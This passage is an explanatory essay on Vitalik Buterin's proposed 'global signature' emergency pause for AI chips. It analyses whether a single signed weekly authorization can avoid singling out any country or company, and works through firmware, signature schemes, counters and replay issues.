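# Global Signatures for AI Chips: Can a Shutdown Switch Be Built That Cannot Single Anyone Out?

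## Chips that need regular permission to run, and the all-or-nothing proposal

A global signature is a digitally signed message that would let every AI chip of a certain design keep working for a fixed period, such as a week. If no new message arrives by the end of the period, the chips stop or slow down. Every chip needs the same message, which is meant to ensure that the bodies signing it can only let all the chips run or none of them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, sketched the idea in *d/acc* (2025) as an emergency brake on AI development, but nobody has built the system.

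The brake would act on chips because the most capable AI models need very large numbers of specialised processors. These sit in data centres and are quite different from the parts in a laptop. Few factories make them, and large companies own those factories. For that reason, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the factories as easier to regulate than those that make prescription drugs. Below, a compliant chip is one that needs the signed message to run, a signatory is a body whose signature the chip requires, and an epoch is the period that one message covers.

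### Why the chips stop by default

A remote "off" command can stop a chip only if it reaches the chip. An owner who wants to keep computing can disconnect the data centre from the internet, filter the incoming traffic, or move the machines into a room that blocks radio signals. The chip cannot distinguish a blocked command from one that was never sent, so it keeps running.

Renewable permission reverses the owner's incentive to isolate the chip. The chip stops when its current authorization expires unless a new one arrives, so even an owner with a shielded, offline data centre wants the new authorization and will carry it in on a memory stick if necessary. The signatories can stop the chip by issuing no new authorization, without locating it or even knowing that it exists. Railways use the same principle in the dead man's handle, which applies the brakes unless the driver keeps holding it.

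This arrangement has drawbacks. The first is delay. If the signatories decide on a Tuesday to stop, chips that already hold that week's message keep running until the week ends, or longer if the signatories have signed several weeks in advance. The second is that chips can stop by accident. A lost key, a cyberattack on a signatory or a quarrel between signatories would halt every compliant chip. The third is that owners, who can no longer gain anything by blocking messages, will instead try to remove the check from the chip, forge a message or make an old one pass as new.

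### Keys, signatures, firmware and ledgers

The scheme relies on a few standard tools, the first of which is a pair of keys. The private key is a long secret number. Its owner computes the public key from it and can share the public key freely, because computing the private key from the public one is infeasible. The owner can use the private key to sign a message, which produces a short string of data called a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. If someone changes even one character of the message, the check fails.

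Checking a signature requires no secret, so every compliant AI chip can carry the same public keys, and a thief who takes one apart finds nothing that would help forge a signature. A signature is also just data, so once it is public, anyone can copy it for a million chips as easily as for one.

A signature check is of little use if the chip's owner can delete it. The check would probably sit in the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, which the manufacturer can usually replace with a signed update. Secure boot protects the firmware. When the chip powers on, a small piece of code permanently fixed in the hardware verifies the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, and the chip starts only if that signature is valid. Compliant chips would therefore depend on two kinds of signature: the manufacturer's, on the firmware, and the signatories', on the message for each epoch.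 Whoever controls the manufacturer's key could sign firmware that changes or removes the check on the signatories' signatures.

The remaining two tools, ledgers and zero-knowledge proofs, concern publicity. A ledger is a public record that people can add entries to but not remove them from. In a blockchain, many computers hold copies of the record and agree on each addition. In a transparency log, one operator keeps the record in a form that lets outsiders detect tampering. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Some of these proofs are short and quick to check, even when the statement concerns a lot of data. A chip could not download a whole blockchain every week, but it could plausibly check a short proof that a certain entry is on it.

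### What Buterin proposed

Buterin uses the term d/acc, which stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, for a programme of speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. Slowing the world's computers does not fit easily into that programme, and he came to the idea through an objection. Critics in the AI safety field had told him that if superintelligence might be only a few years away, building good defences would take too long, and somebody would also have to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his earlier writing and asked what regulation he would support in that case.

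His first answer was legal liability. He would place it mainly on the users of AI, then on the companies that deploy and develop it, and perhaps also on the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to do catastrophic harm. This would give all of them a reason to secure their systems. He would turn to hardware only if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability rules. He concedes that liability does little about militaries and other actors that are in practice above the law.

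The essay describes the design in only two sentences. Manufacturers would fit industrial-scale AI hardware, but not consumer hardware, with a trusted chip. The chip would let the equipment keep running only if it received all three required signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would not refer to any particular chip. The chips could optionally require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatories had published the signatures on a blockchain, which would make it harder to pass them secretly to a favoured owner.

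Buterin does not say which bodies he has in mind or why he requires all three to sign. Under his rule, any one of them can halt every compliant chip by declining to sign, which a single signatory could not do if two signatures were enough. Restarting the chips takes all three. Because of the condition about military ties, one independent body can prevent the other two from keeping the chips running through a crisis on their own, but a signatory with military ties could also impose a stop on everyone else. A year-long pause would require 52 missing messages in a row, and the sketch contains no procedure for overruling a signatory that refuses to end it.

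The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of preparation in a "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of work in complacent times. He deliberately stops short of 100%, because cutting the last few percent would require kill switches in consumer laptops and draconian pressure on small countries. He also thinks people would resist extending the scheme to ordinary computers, because having to connect them to the internet every week would be such a nuisance.

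If compliant chips stop completely and all other hardware keeps running, the size of the cut equals the compliant share of the world's computing power. A 90% cut requires nine units of compliant computing power for every unit of the rest, and a 99% cut requires ninety-nine. Buterin writes of hardware as it "gets produced", which leaves out the chips already in use. The switch would have a weak effect in its first years and would reach its intended strength only once new chips provided many times the computing power of the old ones.

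He prefers to act on hardware because rules written around today's AI go out of date. His example is SB-1047, a California bill that applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. He thinks total computing power is a steadier target, since several generations of AI have depended heavily on it, and cutting it by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide whether people can still stop a runaway system. A hardware brake would also have little effect on developers unless it was used. He writes that liability and the hardware brake both "have holes in them", and that both are temporary, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

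### Nobody exempted, nobody singled out

The rest of the proposal depends on Buterin's claim that there would be "no practical way" to authorize one device without authorizing all the others. Two political promises follow from this claim, but he spells out only one.

He argues that this design would prevent exemptions. He expects that if AI causes a catastrophe, militaries will most likely be responsible, and he observes that governments by default exempt their own armed forces, and the companies close to them, from safety rules they pass. Officials would likewise grant exceptions to a legal shutdown order, first for defence work and then for a contractor. If chips instead stop because a message they all need is missing, officials cannot exempt any of them, and random inspections could confirm that the hardware is built as required. This argument holds only for chips that contain the lock,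 and a government could still try to have some made without it.

The second promise is that no one can switch off one country's or one company's chips while everyone else's keep running. He implies this with the phrase "all-or-nothing" and with his remark that if limits are necessary, they should bind everyone "on an equal footing". This promise needs no separate mechanism, because an exemption and a selective shutdown both require some chips to have permission while others lack it. That cannot happen if authorizing any chip authorizes them all. A device-specific licence, valid for only one identified chip, would allow both exemptions and selective shutdowns.

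Governments mostly discuss AI hardware policy in terms of export controls, which restrict who may buy advanced chips. Buterin describes the attitude behind them as "we trust our side, but not the other side". He has the same complaint about Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to limit how many machines it runs. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of concentrated power. His alternative, the global signature, is meant for a world in which rivals do not trust each other. A country can more easily accept a shutdown switch if its rival cannot use it without shutting down its own chips too. This reasoning assumes that both sides depend on compliant chips to a similar degree.

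### The idea since January 2025

Buterin returned to the idea of a pause in December 2025, when the US senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the building of large AI data centres. According to Basu, in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI*, he answered that it would be better to build a "pause button" able to cut computing power by 90 to 99% if the risks became more acute. He also thought that limits on very large installations might slow AI in a safer way. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) adds that he wanted to treat such clusters differently from consumer hardware. The 90 to 99% target and the exemption for consumers had not changed in almost a year. By November 2026, according to Francis (2026) in *Crypto Bubble Check*, he was backing a slowdown of the data centre race itself.

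Later that month, Buterin made the moral case for equal treatment at greater length in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He attacks what Alexander calls plan C, in which the most safety-minded AI companies build dangerous systems first, pause among themselves, and use their lead to make the technology safe. Buterin considers this functionally the same as open nationalism about AI, because both plans start from the premise that "we are the good guys". He argues instead for an ethic he says he learned from Alexander's own earlier essays, which is to treat others in ways that would improve the world if everybody did the same. The essay also proposes a new technical idea, a "transparent sandbox". EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes it as splitting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, between several jurisdictions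 so that no single organization could easily control the full set. Like the three signatures, it spreads control over several parties, but it applies to one model rather than to the world's chips.

In the part of his reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. So the two men differ mainly over what to do if the first choice fails, and a global signature is a tool for making the first choice work. Others are interested in such tools too. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger argues for stopping AI by way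 of the chips.

In December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, though without an immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not name the systems. Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Days later, the Ethereum Foundation called BN254, a mathematical curve that some zero-knowledge proofs rely on, insecure. Buterin's own view was that the cryptography of Ethereum's validators, the computers that confirm its entries, was no longer comfortably safe (Halvorsen, 2026, *Buterin*).

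With a global signature, someone who could forge the three signatures could secretly keep their own chips running through a pause, which is the exemption the scheme should make impossible. If the proof system were also broken, they could fake the publication too. AI chips stay in service for years, so their makers would have to choose a signature method likely to outlast the hardware, or be able to replace the method through a firmware update.

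## What it means that a signature cannot target

Buterin's claim that nobody could authorize one device without authorizing all the others depends on the chip's acceptance rule, the test that determines whether a message lets the chip keep running. A global signature is the same for every chip, but chips can respond differently to the same message.

### A rule that treats every chip alike

As a function, the acceptance rule looks like this:

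A(m, t, d) = 1 if the chip may run, and 0 if it must stop.

Here m is the message, t is the current epoch, and d is all the data particular to the chip, such as its serial number, its secret keys, its production batch, its location and any record of its owner. The rule is non-discriminating if, for every message m, every epoch t, and any two chips with data d and d′,

A(m, t, d) = A(m, t, d′).

A message that works for one chip in a given epoch works for every chip in that epoch. A chip may still have a serial number or a way to determine its location, as long as neither affects whether the message works.

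Giving every chip the same rule does not guarantee that a signature cannot target. Under the rule "Run if the signatories have signed this week's number," one signed message works for every chip. Adding "together with your serial number" would allow targeting, because each chip would then need a different message, even though every chip would still have the same rule.

The definition covers all of a chip's data because harmless-looking facts can reveal its owner or country. If a factory filled one country's order in March, a rule that rejected chips made in March would stop that country's chips. The epoch t also has to be common to all chips. If each chip relies on its own clock instead, the clock reading is part of d, and a manufacturer that set one customer's clocks fast could make valid messages expire early for that customer.

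Buterin had described this quality more generally in a 2020 essay for Nakamoto. He called a mechanism "credibly neutral" if people can easily see from its design that it does not discriminate for or against anyone in particular. Paying a fixed reward to anyone who adds a block to a blockchain meets this standard, but paying Bob a thousand coins for his good work does not. He also argued for simplicity, because a designer with fifty interacting parameters can probably find settings that produce almost any desired outcome, while a designer with one or two would find this much harder. A non-discriminating acceptance rule has only two inputs, the message and the epoch.

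The neutrality must also be credible. Buterin wrote that participants must see that the mechanism is fair and see that the others see it too, because otherwise they will expect the others to abandon it. A government might be satisfied that the acceptance rule is neutral and still refuse to depend on it if it thinks its rival is unconvinced and preparing to leave.

### Stopping one actor by authorizing the rest

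Compliant chips stop unless they receive permission to run, so shutting down one actor means authorizing everyone else. Suppose there are 100 compliant chips, 30 of them in one country. Someone who wanted to halt only those 30 would issue permissions to the other 70. If chips instead ran until told to stop, that person would send 30 stop commands.

An issuer of device-specific licences can authorize exactly 70 chips by licensing them one at a time, but under a non-discriminating rule, no combination of messages can authorize exactly 70.

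Several published designs deliberately include the power to target particular chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (2025) proposes giving each chip a finite budget of computation, which the authorities could refuse to renew because of the owner's legal status or failure to follow safety rules. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), chips need an ongoing signed certificate, and the issuer would cut off a batch that smugglers had diverted. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (2025), a report on building a tamper-resistant supervising processor into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie add the case of a government that claims to have lost some chips and secretly keeps using them. Refusing licences to the missing chips would reassure other governments. A global signature cannot do any of this, because a smuggled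 chip runs on the same weekly message as an honestly purchased one.

Aarne and Petrie also describe a way to make selective shutdowns difficult while keeping device-specific licences. A chip could accept a licence from any one of several major states, so disabling an actor's chips would require all of those states to refuse. This protects any country on good terms with at least one issuer. However, it would work poorly for a general pause, since each issuer could keep its own chips running even if all the others supported the pause. Under Buterin's three-signature rule, by contrast, no signatory can keep its own chips running alone.

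### Five premises

A non-discriminating rule does not by itself make a selective shutdown impossible. The full argument needs five premises:

1. Every compliant chip applies the same rule.
2. The rule ignores the chip's identity, owner and location.
3. Anyone can obtain a message that works for anyone.
4. Nobody can change the rule for some chips only.
5. The compliant chips are the ones that everyone relies on.

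Suppose a chip in country Y is running this week. It must hold a message that its rule accepts. A chip in country X applies the same rule, and the result does not depend on who owns the chip, so it would accept that message too. The owner in X can obtain the message, and nobody has altered the rule in that chip, so it can also run. The signatories therefore cannot stop X's chips while Y's keep running.

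The first four premises imply that a global signature treats all compliant chips equally, but governments care about how it affects countries. If country X did all its AI work on compliant chips and country Y did all of its work on other hardware, withholding the signature would stop only X. Only the premise about coverage, the compliant share of each actor's AI computing power, rules out this case.

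The premise that cryptography supports most strongly is that the rule ignores identity. Checking a signature against a given public key produces the same answer on every chip, and if the signed text contains only an epoch value, the chip has nothing to compare with its serial number. Anyone who can read the specification can confirm this. The separate premise that all the chips apply the same rule depends on whether the chips in the data centre follow the specification, and for that people have to trust the factories or inspect the chips.

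The premise about access rests partly on cryptography. Once one owner has shared a signature with the others, the signatories cannot take it back. But the cryptography does not require the signatories to release the first copy publicly, and Buterin's optional proof of publication is meant to narrow that gap.

The other premises are mainly institutional. A signature can prove that a firmware update came from the manufacturer, but not that the manufacturer sent everyone the same update. Coverage depends on who bought which chips, and no cryptographic check on a compliant chip can show how many other chips its owner has.

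Buterin's 2020 essay in Nakamoto gives four rules for building neutral mechanisms, which support most of these premises. He advised designers to leave specific people and outcomes out of the mechanism, make its rules and their execution publicly verifiable, keep it simple, and change it rarely. The reason he gave for the last rule applies directly to firmware, because each change gives the designers a new chance to favour their friends, using up-to-date knowledge of who would benefit. None of the four rules guarantees equal coverage. Buterin conceded that "neutrality is never total", and noted that blockchain rewards favour people with good access to hardware and cheap electricity. A global signature would similarly favour people with plenty of hardware that does not need the signature.

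### Places, batches and receivers

The region lock in Aarne and Petrie's report shows why the definition has to mention location. A chip with this lock shuts down unless it can verify that it is close enough to an authorized "landmark" server, which it could do by timing the server's reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the server is at most about 150 kilometres away. Aarne and Petrie present the lock as less open to abuse than device-specific licences, because the owner of the servers has some control over where chips work but cannot single out individual devices.

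Switching off the landmark server cannot stop just one of two rival companies with data centres in the same city, because it stops both. But switching off all the servers in one country would stop every locked chip there and leave chips elsewhere running. The lock therefore passes a test based only on identity but fails the full definition. How finely it can target depends on the permitted distance. A radius of 150 kilometres may include a dozen owners, while a radius of one kilometre may include only one data centre, so that choosing a place amounts to choosing an owner. The protection for individual devices also assumes that the server cannot identify the chip making a request. If it could, it might leave some chips' requests unanswered.

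Separate keys for each production batch are a harder case, because no chip checks its identity, owner or location. Suppose there are twenty batches, each with its own built-in public key. In every epoch the signatories sign the same epoch value twenty times, and each chip checks the signature that matches its key. If they leave out the seventh signature, the seventh batch stops. The built-in key is part of the chip's data d, so this design fails the definition even if nobody intends to misuse it. The practical danger depends on who bought the batch. Stopping a batch sold to hundreds of buyers in many countries would be a crude way to attack any one of them, but stopping a batch that filled one government's order would target that government.

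*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) suggests batch keys as a way to limit the damage from a stolen key. A non-discriminating alternative would be to build all twenty public keys into every chip and require all twenty signatures. A thief would then need every key, and the signatories could no longer leave out a single batch. However, losing any one key would stop all the chips.

GPS, the US satellite navigation system, is a historical case. Its satellites broadcast to everyone, and for ten years they deliberately broadcast errors. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), early tests had shown that the civilian signal was much more accurate than its designers had expected, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting it for national security. On 25 March 1990 the Department of Defense activated Selective Availability, which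 varied the timing of the satellites' clocks and could also add false data about their orbits. The official accuracy for civilians was 100 metres, but receivers with the right encryption keys could remove the errors.

The broadcast m was the same for everyone, but its effect depended on whether the receiver's data d contained a key. The US Department of Defense's *Global Positioning System Precise Positioning Service Performance Standard* (2007) describes the more precise service as available primarily to the militaries of the United States and its allies. Selective Availability could therefore exempt a privileged class of users, which is what Buterin wants to prevent. A shutdown scheme would repeat this design if some chips contained a secret key that let them run without the weekly message.

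However, Selective Availability could only be applied to all receivers without keys or to none. The government's *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) states that it could not be applied region by region. The National Research Council reports that the Department of Defense removed the errors during the Persian Gulf War and the first operations in Haiti. This made civilian receivers everywhere more accurate, including any that the other side was using.

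President Bill Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, announced that the degradation would end at midnight on 1 May. An official forecast, *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, predicted that civilian accuracy would improve from within 100 metres to within 20. The change took effect on all the satellites at once. More than a year later, the government's *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* still included a question from someone who had heard that the feature would stay on in certain parts of the world, with the answer that this was false. The suspicion had no technical basis, but ordinary users had to take the operator's word for that, and Buterin's demand for credible neutrality addresses this weakness.

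The government promised never to use the feature again, but it remained on the satellites. According to the official page *Selective Availability*, the government announced only in September 2007 that it would buy the next generation of satellites without the feature, to make the 2000 decision permanent and remove a source of uncertainty for civilian users. Governments asked to depend on a global signature would have similar reasons to prefer chips with no selective function over a promise that nobody will use one.

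### No new power to target, or no such power at all

The government gave up Selective Availability, the global degradation of GPS, partly because it had a more precise tool. In the same statement, Clinton said that the United States had demonstrated the ability to deny GPS signals to a particular region when its security was at risk. *Global Positioning System* (2016), a section of the US Code, also requires the Secretary of Defense to develop other measures against hostile use that would make Selective Availability unnecessary. A country worried about losing navigation in a war would have taken little comfort from knowing that Selective Availability could not single it out, because the United States could deny GPS to its region by other means.

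The same problem arises with AI chips, where "cannot target" could mean either of two standards. Under the modest standard, the scheme may make only one new group of chips possible to stop, the group of all compliant chips. Under the strict standard, nobody may be able to stop any other group, such as one country's or one company's chips, by any means. Buterin's claim concerns the act of authorization, so even if it is completely true, it establishes only the modest standard.

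No chip design could meet the strict version. A government can cut the electricity to a data centre on its own territory, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists unplugging particular chips, particular servers or a whole site among the ways to stop them. A manufacturer can stop providing the software its chips need to stay useful. Governments can also decide who receives the chips. The United States has required licences for sales of certain advanced chips to China since 2022, and in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers there, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports.

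A newer American rule targets owners more directly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule is meant to stop customers from getting around existing restrictions by using chips remotely through data centres in third countries. It took effect on 19 November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing computing power above a set threshold to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or certain other countries. The rule also covers related software and technology. The licence requirement therefore depends on who the customer is and where its parent company is based, facts that a non-discriminating acceptance rule leaves out.

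The modest standard is still worth having because existing powers are limited. An export ban mostly affects future deliveries. Chips without software updates become less useful only gradually. A government can order a power cut only where it has authority. Device-specific licences would remove these limits, because their issuer could stop chips already installed in a rival's data centre on the other side of the world within one licence period. A global signature that satisfied all five premises would not give anyone that power.

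A global signature could, however, unintentionally make it more damaging to cut a country's internet connection. Today, if an enemy does this, the country can keep using the chips in its data centres. If those chips needed a weekly message, the same blockade might stop them. Petrie considers a similar failure in a system of individual licences, and proposes validity periods long enough to restore communication, with satellite links or physically transported storage devices as a fallback. A global signature is easier to deliver by these routes because it is short and public, and one copy serves the whole country, but the epoch still has to be long enough for that copy to arrive.

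Aarne and Petrie mention a targeted veto as one possible way to preserve the balance of power between states. Each bloc would be able to disable much of the others' AI computing power. They do not expect blocs to use this veto regularly. Its purpose would be to give states that were falling behind some leverage to persuade the leaders to slow down or share technology. A signatory to a global signature would have leverage too, but using it would also stop the signatory's own compliant chips. The threat would therefore be less credible the more a country had to lose from a shutdown, for example because it depended heavily on AI.

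The parties to an agreement might also want to keep the older forms of targeting. If one country broke a pause with a secret stock of non-compliant chips, the signatories could not punish it by withholding the signature, because every compliant chip would already be off. They would have to use trade restrictions, sanctions or other pressure, all of which single somebody out.

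## How one signed message authorizes every chip

Nobody has published a full specification for a global signature, but an existing design for device-specific licences comes close. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence as a small file with three entries: how many clock cycles the chip may run for, which chip the licence is for, and a licence number. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits. Before using a licence, the chip compares the identity in the file with its own. Petrie warns that without this comparison an owner could use one licence on thousands of chips. A global signature deliberately omits the comparison so that one message can authorize every chip.

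### The message and the chip's checks

The signed message could be as short as this:

```
label    AI-CHIP-RUN-V1            16 bytes
epoch    148                        8 bytes
expiry   8 March 2027, 00:00 UTC    8 bytes
```

The label identifies the signature's purpose, so nobody can reuse a signature the same body made for something else. The epoch value, here a plain number, puts the messages in order. The expiry is when the authorization ends, though a chip can enforce it only with a reliable clock.

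If all three signatories want the chips to keep running, each signs these 32 bytes with its private key and publishes the signature. With a common signature method, each signature takes 64 bytes, so the message and its three signatures total 224 bytes. They can be sent by any route, and owners do not need to trust the carrier, because an altered message fails the check.

The chip then runs a program like this one:

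```
LABEL, KEY[1..3], BUDGET        # identical in every chip

on receiving (label, epoch, expiry, sig[1..3]):
    message = label + epoch + expiry
    if label differs from LABEL:                 reject
    for i = 1 to 3:
        if sig[i] fails for message and KEY[i]:  reject
    if epoch <= last_epoch:                      reject
    last_epoch = epoch          # save this first
    allowance  = BUDGET

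on every clock cycle:
    if allowance = 0:  halt and wait for a message
    allowance = allowance - 1
```

This program does not read a serial number, an owner or a location. Much as in the off-switch that Petrie designed in 2025, the allowance is zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid authorization arrives and falls as the chip works. His earlier paper gives a sample licence for 10^15 clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.65 billion cycles per second would use up in almost exactly a week. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops computing, reports that it has no authorization, and waits. It could avoid a weekly interruption by storing the next message in advance, as Petrie suggests for his licences.

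The comparison with `last_epoch` could let the signatories shut down chips selectively with a valid signature. That number differs from chip to chip, so it belongs to the data d that a non-discriminating rule has to ignore. Usually this is harmless, because a chip refuses a message only after using that message or a later one. But suppose the signatories secretly signed a message with the epoch number one million and got it into one company's chips, for instance through malware. Those chips would run for one more week and then refuse all ordinary messages, whose epoch numbers would be too low.

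A stricter comparison would prevent it. In drand, a public randomness service, each server stores a new entry only if its number is exactly one higher than the last, according to drand's *Concepts*. Chips could apply the same rule. A chip that had spent months in storage would then have to process every missed message in order, a small nuisance when each is a few hundred bytes.

### Three signatures or one

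The program above checks three signatures, but the signatories could instead combine theirs into one, either by aggregation, which adds up finished signatures, or by threshold signing, in which each signatory holds a share of a single key.

Both work well with BLS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Lynn and Shacham. A BLS private key is a number x. The signer converts the message m into a point H(m) on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be added together, and multiplies that point by x. The result is the signature. Three signatures on the same message therefore add up neatly:

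x₁H(m) + x₂H(m) + x₃H(m) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)H(m)

The sum is a single point, no longer than one signature, and a chip can check it against the sum of the three public keys.

*BLS Signatures*, a draft technical specification by Boneh, Bradley and colleagues (2026), describes a known weakness of aggregation called the rogue-key attack. The third body could wait until it has seen the other two public keys, P₁ and P₂, and then announce X − P₁ − P₂ as its own, where X is a public key whose private key it knows. The three keys would add up to X, so the third body could sign on behalf of all three. To prevent this, each body would have to prove that it knows the private key behind its public key before the manufacturer builds that key into the chips.

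In threshold signing, nobody holds the whole private key. As drand's *Cryptography* explains, the signatories jointly create a random polynomial whose value at zero is the private key, and each receives the value at one other point as its share. If two of three signatories are enough, the polynomial is a straight line, which any two points determine. If all three must sign, it is a parabola, which takes three points. Each signatory makes a partial signature with its share, and anyone can combine enough partial signatures into a full one without reconstructing the key.

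*RFC 9591*, by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, specifies another threshold method, FROST. Software that checks ordinary signatures of the widely used Ed25519 type also accepts FROST signatures. FROST signers have to exchange messages in two rounds for every signature, whereas BLS signers each send only one partial signature. The software library *oxicrypto-sig 0.1.0*, listed on Docs.rs, reproduces the specification's test case with a 64-byte signature.

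For comparison, Boneh and colleagues give 64 bytes for a signature and 32 for a public key in ECDSA, the older method that Petrie chose for his off-switch. BLS offers either 48-byte signatures with 96-byte public keys or the reverse. They recommend the shorter keys for aggregation, since the keys normally take up most of the data. Chips would have the keys built in, so the shorter signatures suit them better. For three signatories who must all sign, the sizes are:

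| Method | Signatures sent each epoch | Public keys in each chip |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate ECDSA signatures | 192 bytes | 96 bytes |
| Three separate BLS signatures | 144 bytes | 288 bytes |
| One aggregated BLS signature | 48 bytes | 96 bytes, if the chip stores only the sum |
| One threshold BLS signature | 48 bytes | 96 bytes |
| One FROST signature | 64 bytes | 32 bytes |

The computation needed to check a signature probably matters more than saving 144 bytes a week, which nobody needs to do. Boneh and colleagues report that a typical laptop takes 79 microseconds to check an ECDSA signature and 2,700 to check a BLS signature. Both times are negligible for a weekly check, but Petrie wants to put thousands of checking circuits into every chip, so the size of each circuit matters. He estimates that a compact ECDSA circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, and a BLS circuit would presumably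 be considerably larger.

Separate signatures also let each signatory use a different method, so a forger would have to break all three. This has looked more important since the cryptographic warnings of December 2026, because the Ethereum validators that Buterin was worried about use BLS signatures.

Threshold signing makes it easier to replace a signatory. The members of a drand network can pass the signing power to a new group by issuing new shares, without changing the public key. If an international body dissolved five years into a chip's life, its successor could take over without any change to the chip. However, inspecting the chip does not reveal who holds the shares. A threshold BLS signature also looks the same whichever members took part, so if two of three shares were enough, a chip could not enforce Buterin's condition that at least one signatory have no military ties.

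BLS also suits a scheme that should not single anyone out, because every owner receives the same bits. Only one BLS signature is valid for a given key and message. ECDSA and FROST use a fresh random number for each signature, so signatories can make many valid signatures for the same message. They could give each owner a different one to trace leaks, or use the choice of signature to send a hidden signal to chips with secret circuitry.

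### A chip that cannot tell the time

A one-week authorization limits a chip only if the chip can tell when a week has passed. *Giving State to the Stateless* (Kaptchuk, Green and Miers, 2019) analyses a similar case, in which a protected processor can reach a public ledger only through a host computer that may be hostile. Without a trusted source of time, the processor cannot tell an old copy of the ledger from a current one, because both come with valid proofs. The paper's solution is to record the program's inputs on the ledger beforehand, so that repeating a step only produces the same result. This would not help with AI chips, because an owner who replays an old authorization gains another week of computing on any task.

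The most direct remedy would be an internal clock. The chip would stop once the clock passed the expiry time in the message. But the clock would need a battery to keep running while the chip was switched off, and the owner has physical control of both. Slowing the clock would let the chip run for longer than the authorized week. If the battery failed, the chip would have to get the time from outside, and someone could give it an old timestamp.

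With a budget of operations, the chip counts its own work instead of measuring time. Slowing the chip down doesn't help the owner, because a slower chip also does less work. The owner might still tamper with the wires that carry the count, so Petrie suggests taking several readings and comparing them.

The budget needs a stored counter, `last_epoch` in the program, that accepts only a higher epoch. Otherwise, an owner could keep refilling the budget by reusing the same message. A chip with neither a budget nor a clock could run on one message forever.

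A restart defeats both if the chip keeps them in ordinary working memory, which is erased when the power is off. Suppose the signatories begin a pause after message 148. A chip uses message 148, runs for a week and halts. Its owner switches it off and on, which resets `last_epoch` to zero. The chip then accepts message 148 again and runs for another week, so an owner could ignore the pause completely by restarting the chips once a week.

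The counter therefore needs memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot rewrite. An owner can rewrite standard flash memory. Petrie notes that signing the stored record would not help, because an owner could save a copy of the signed record and restore it later. He prefers eFuses, which are links that a chip can burn but never restore. Burning one for each weekly message would take about 260 over five years, and he guessed in 2024 that existing chips might have only tens or hundreds to spare. New chips could have more, and in his 2025 paper he allows 2,000 one-time bits for five years of daily licences.

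Such memory can still be attacked. Writing a one-time bit can depend on a high-voltage source outside the protected circuit, and Petrie warns that an attacker might disable that source. The chip should therefore write the new epoch and confirm that the write succeeded before it refills the allowance. Kaptchuk and colleagues point out that tamper-resistant memory makes hardware more expensive, and that attackers have often bypassed it with relatively cheap equipment.

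If a chip saves its counter but not its allowance, an honest owner whose power fails on Tuesday would lose the rest of the week. The chip would have no allowance left, and it would refuse that week's message because it had already used it. An issuer of device-specific licences could send that chip a replacement, but a replacement global signature would also give every other compliant chip an extra week. The chip would therefore have to save its remaining allowance too, which takes secure memory that it can rewrite many times. Daily epochs would instead limit the loss to a day, but they would use up the one-time bits seven times as fast. A chip could avoid storing a counter by generating a nonce for each request, but it would then need its own reply.

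Even if a chip perfectly records which messages it has used, its owner can save messages for later by keeping the chip in storage. A company could store 1,000 compliant chips for the year before a pause, then feed them that year's 52 messages in order and run them all for a year during the pause. Petrie foresaw that owners might stockpile licences, and proposed that regulators issue new ones only after receiving an attestation that the owner had used the old ones. The signatories of a global signature cannot impose this condition, because they cannot refuse an individual owner.

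If the factory sets the counter to the current epoch, the counter and the budget limit a chip to one budget of work for each message published since its manufacture. Within about a week, a pause would stop chips that had been running continuously, but chips with unused messages could run longer. Stopping both at the same time would require a trusted clock.

### Epoch values known in advance, and values nobody can predict

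So far the epoch value has been a plain number, which anyone can predict. In drand, for example, the number of the current round follows directly from the time:

round = ⌊(time now − start time) / length of a round⌋ + 1

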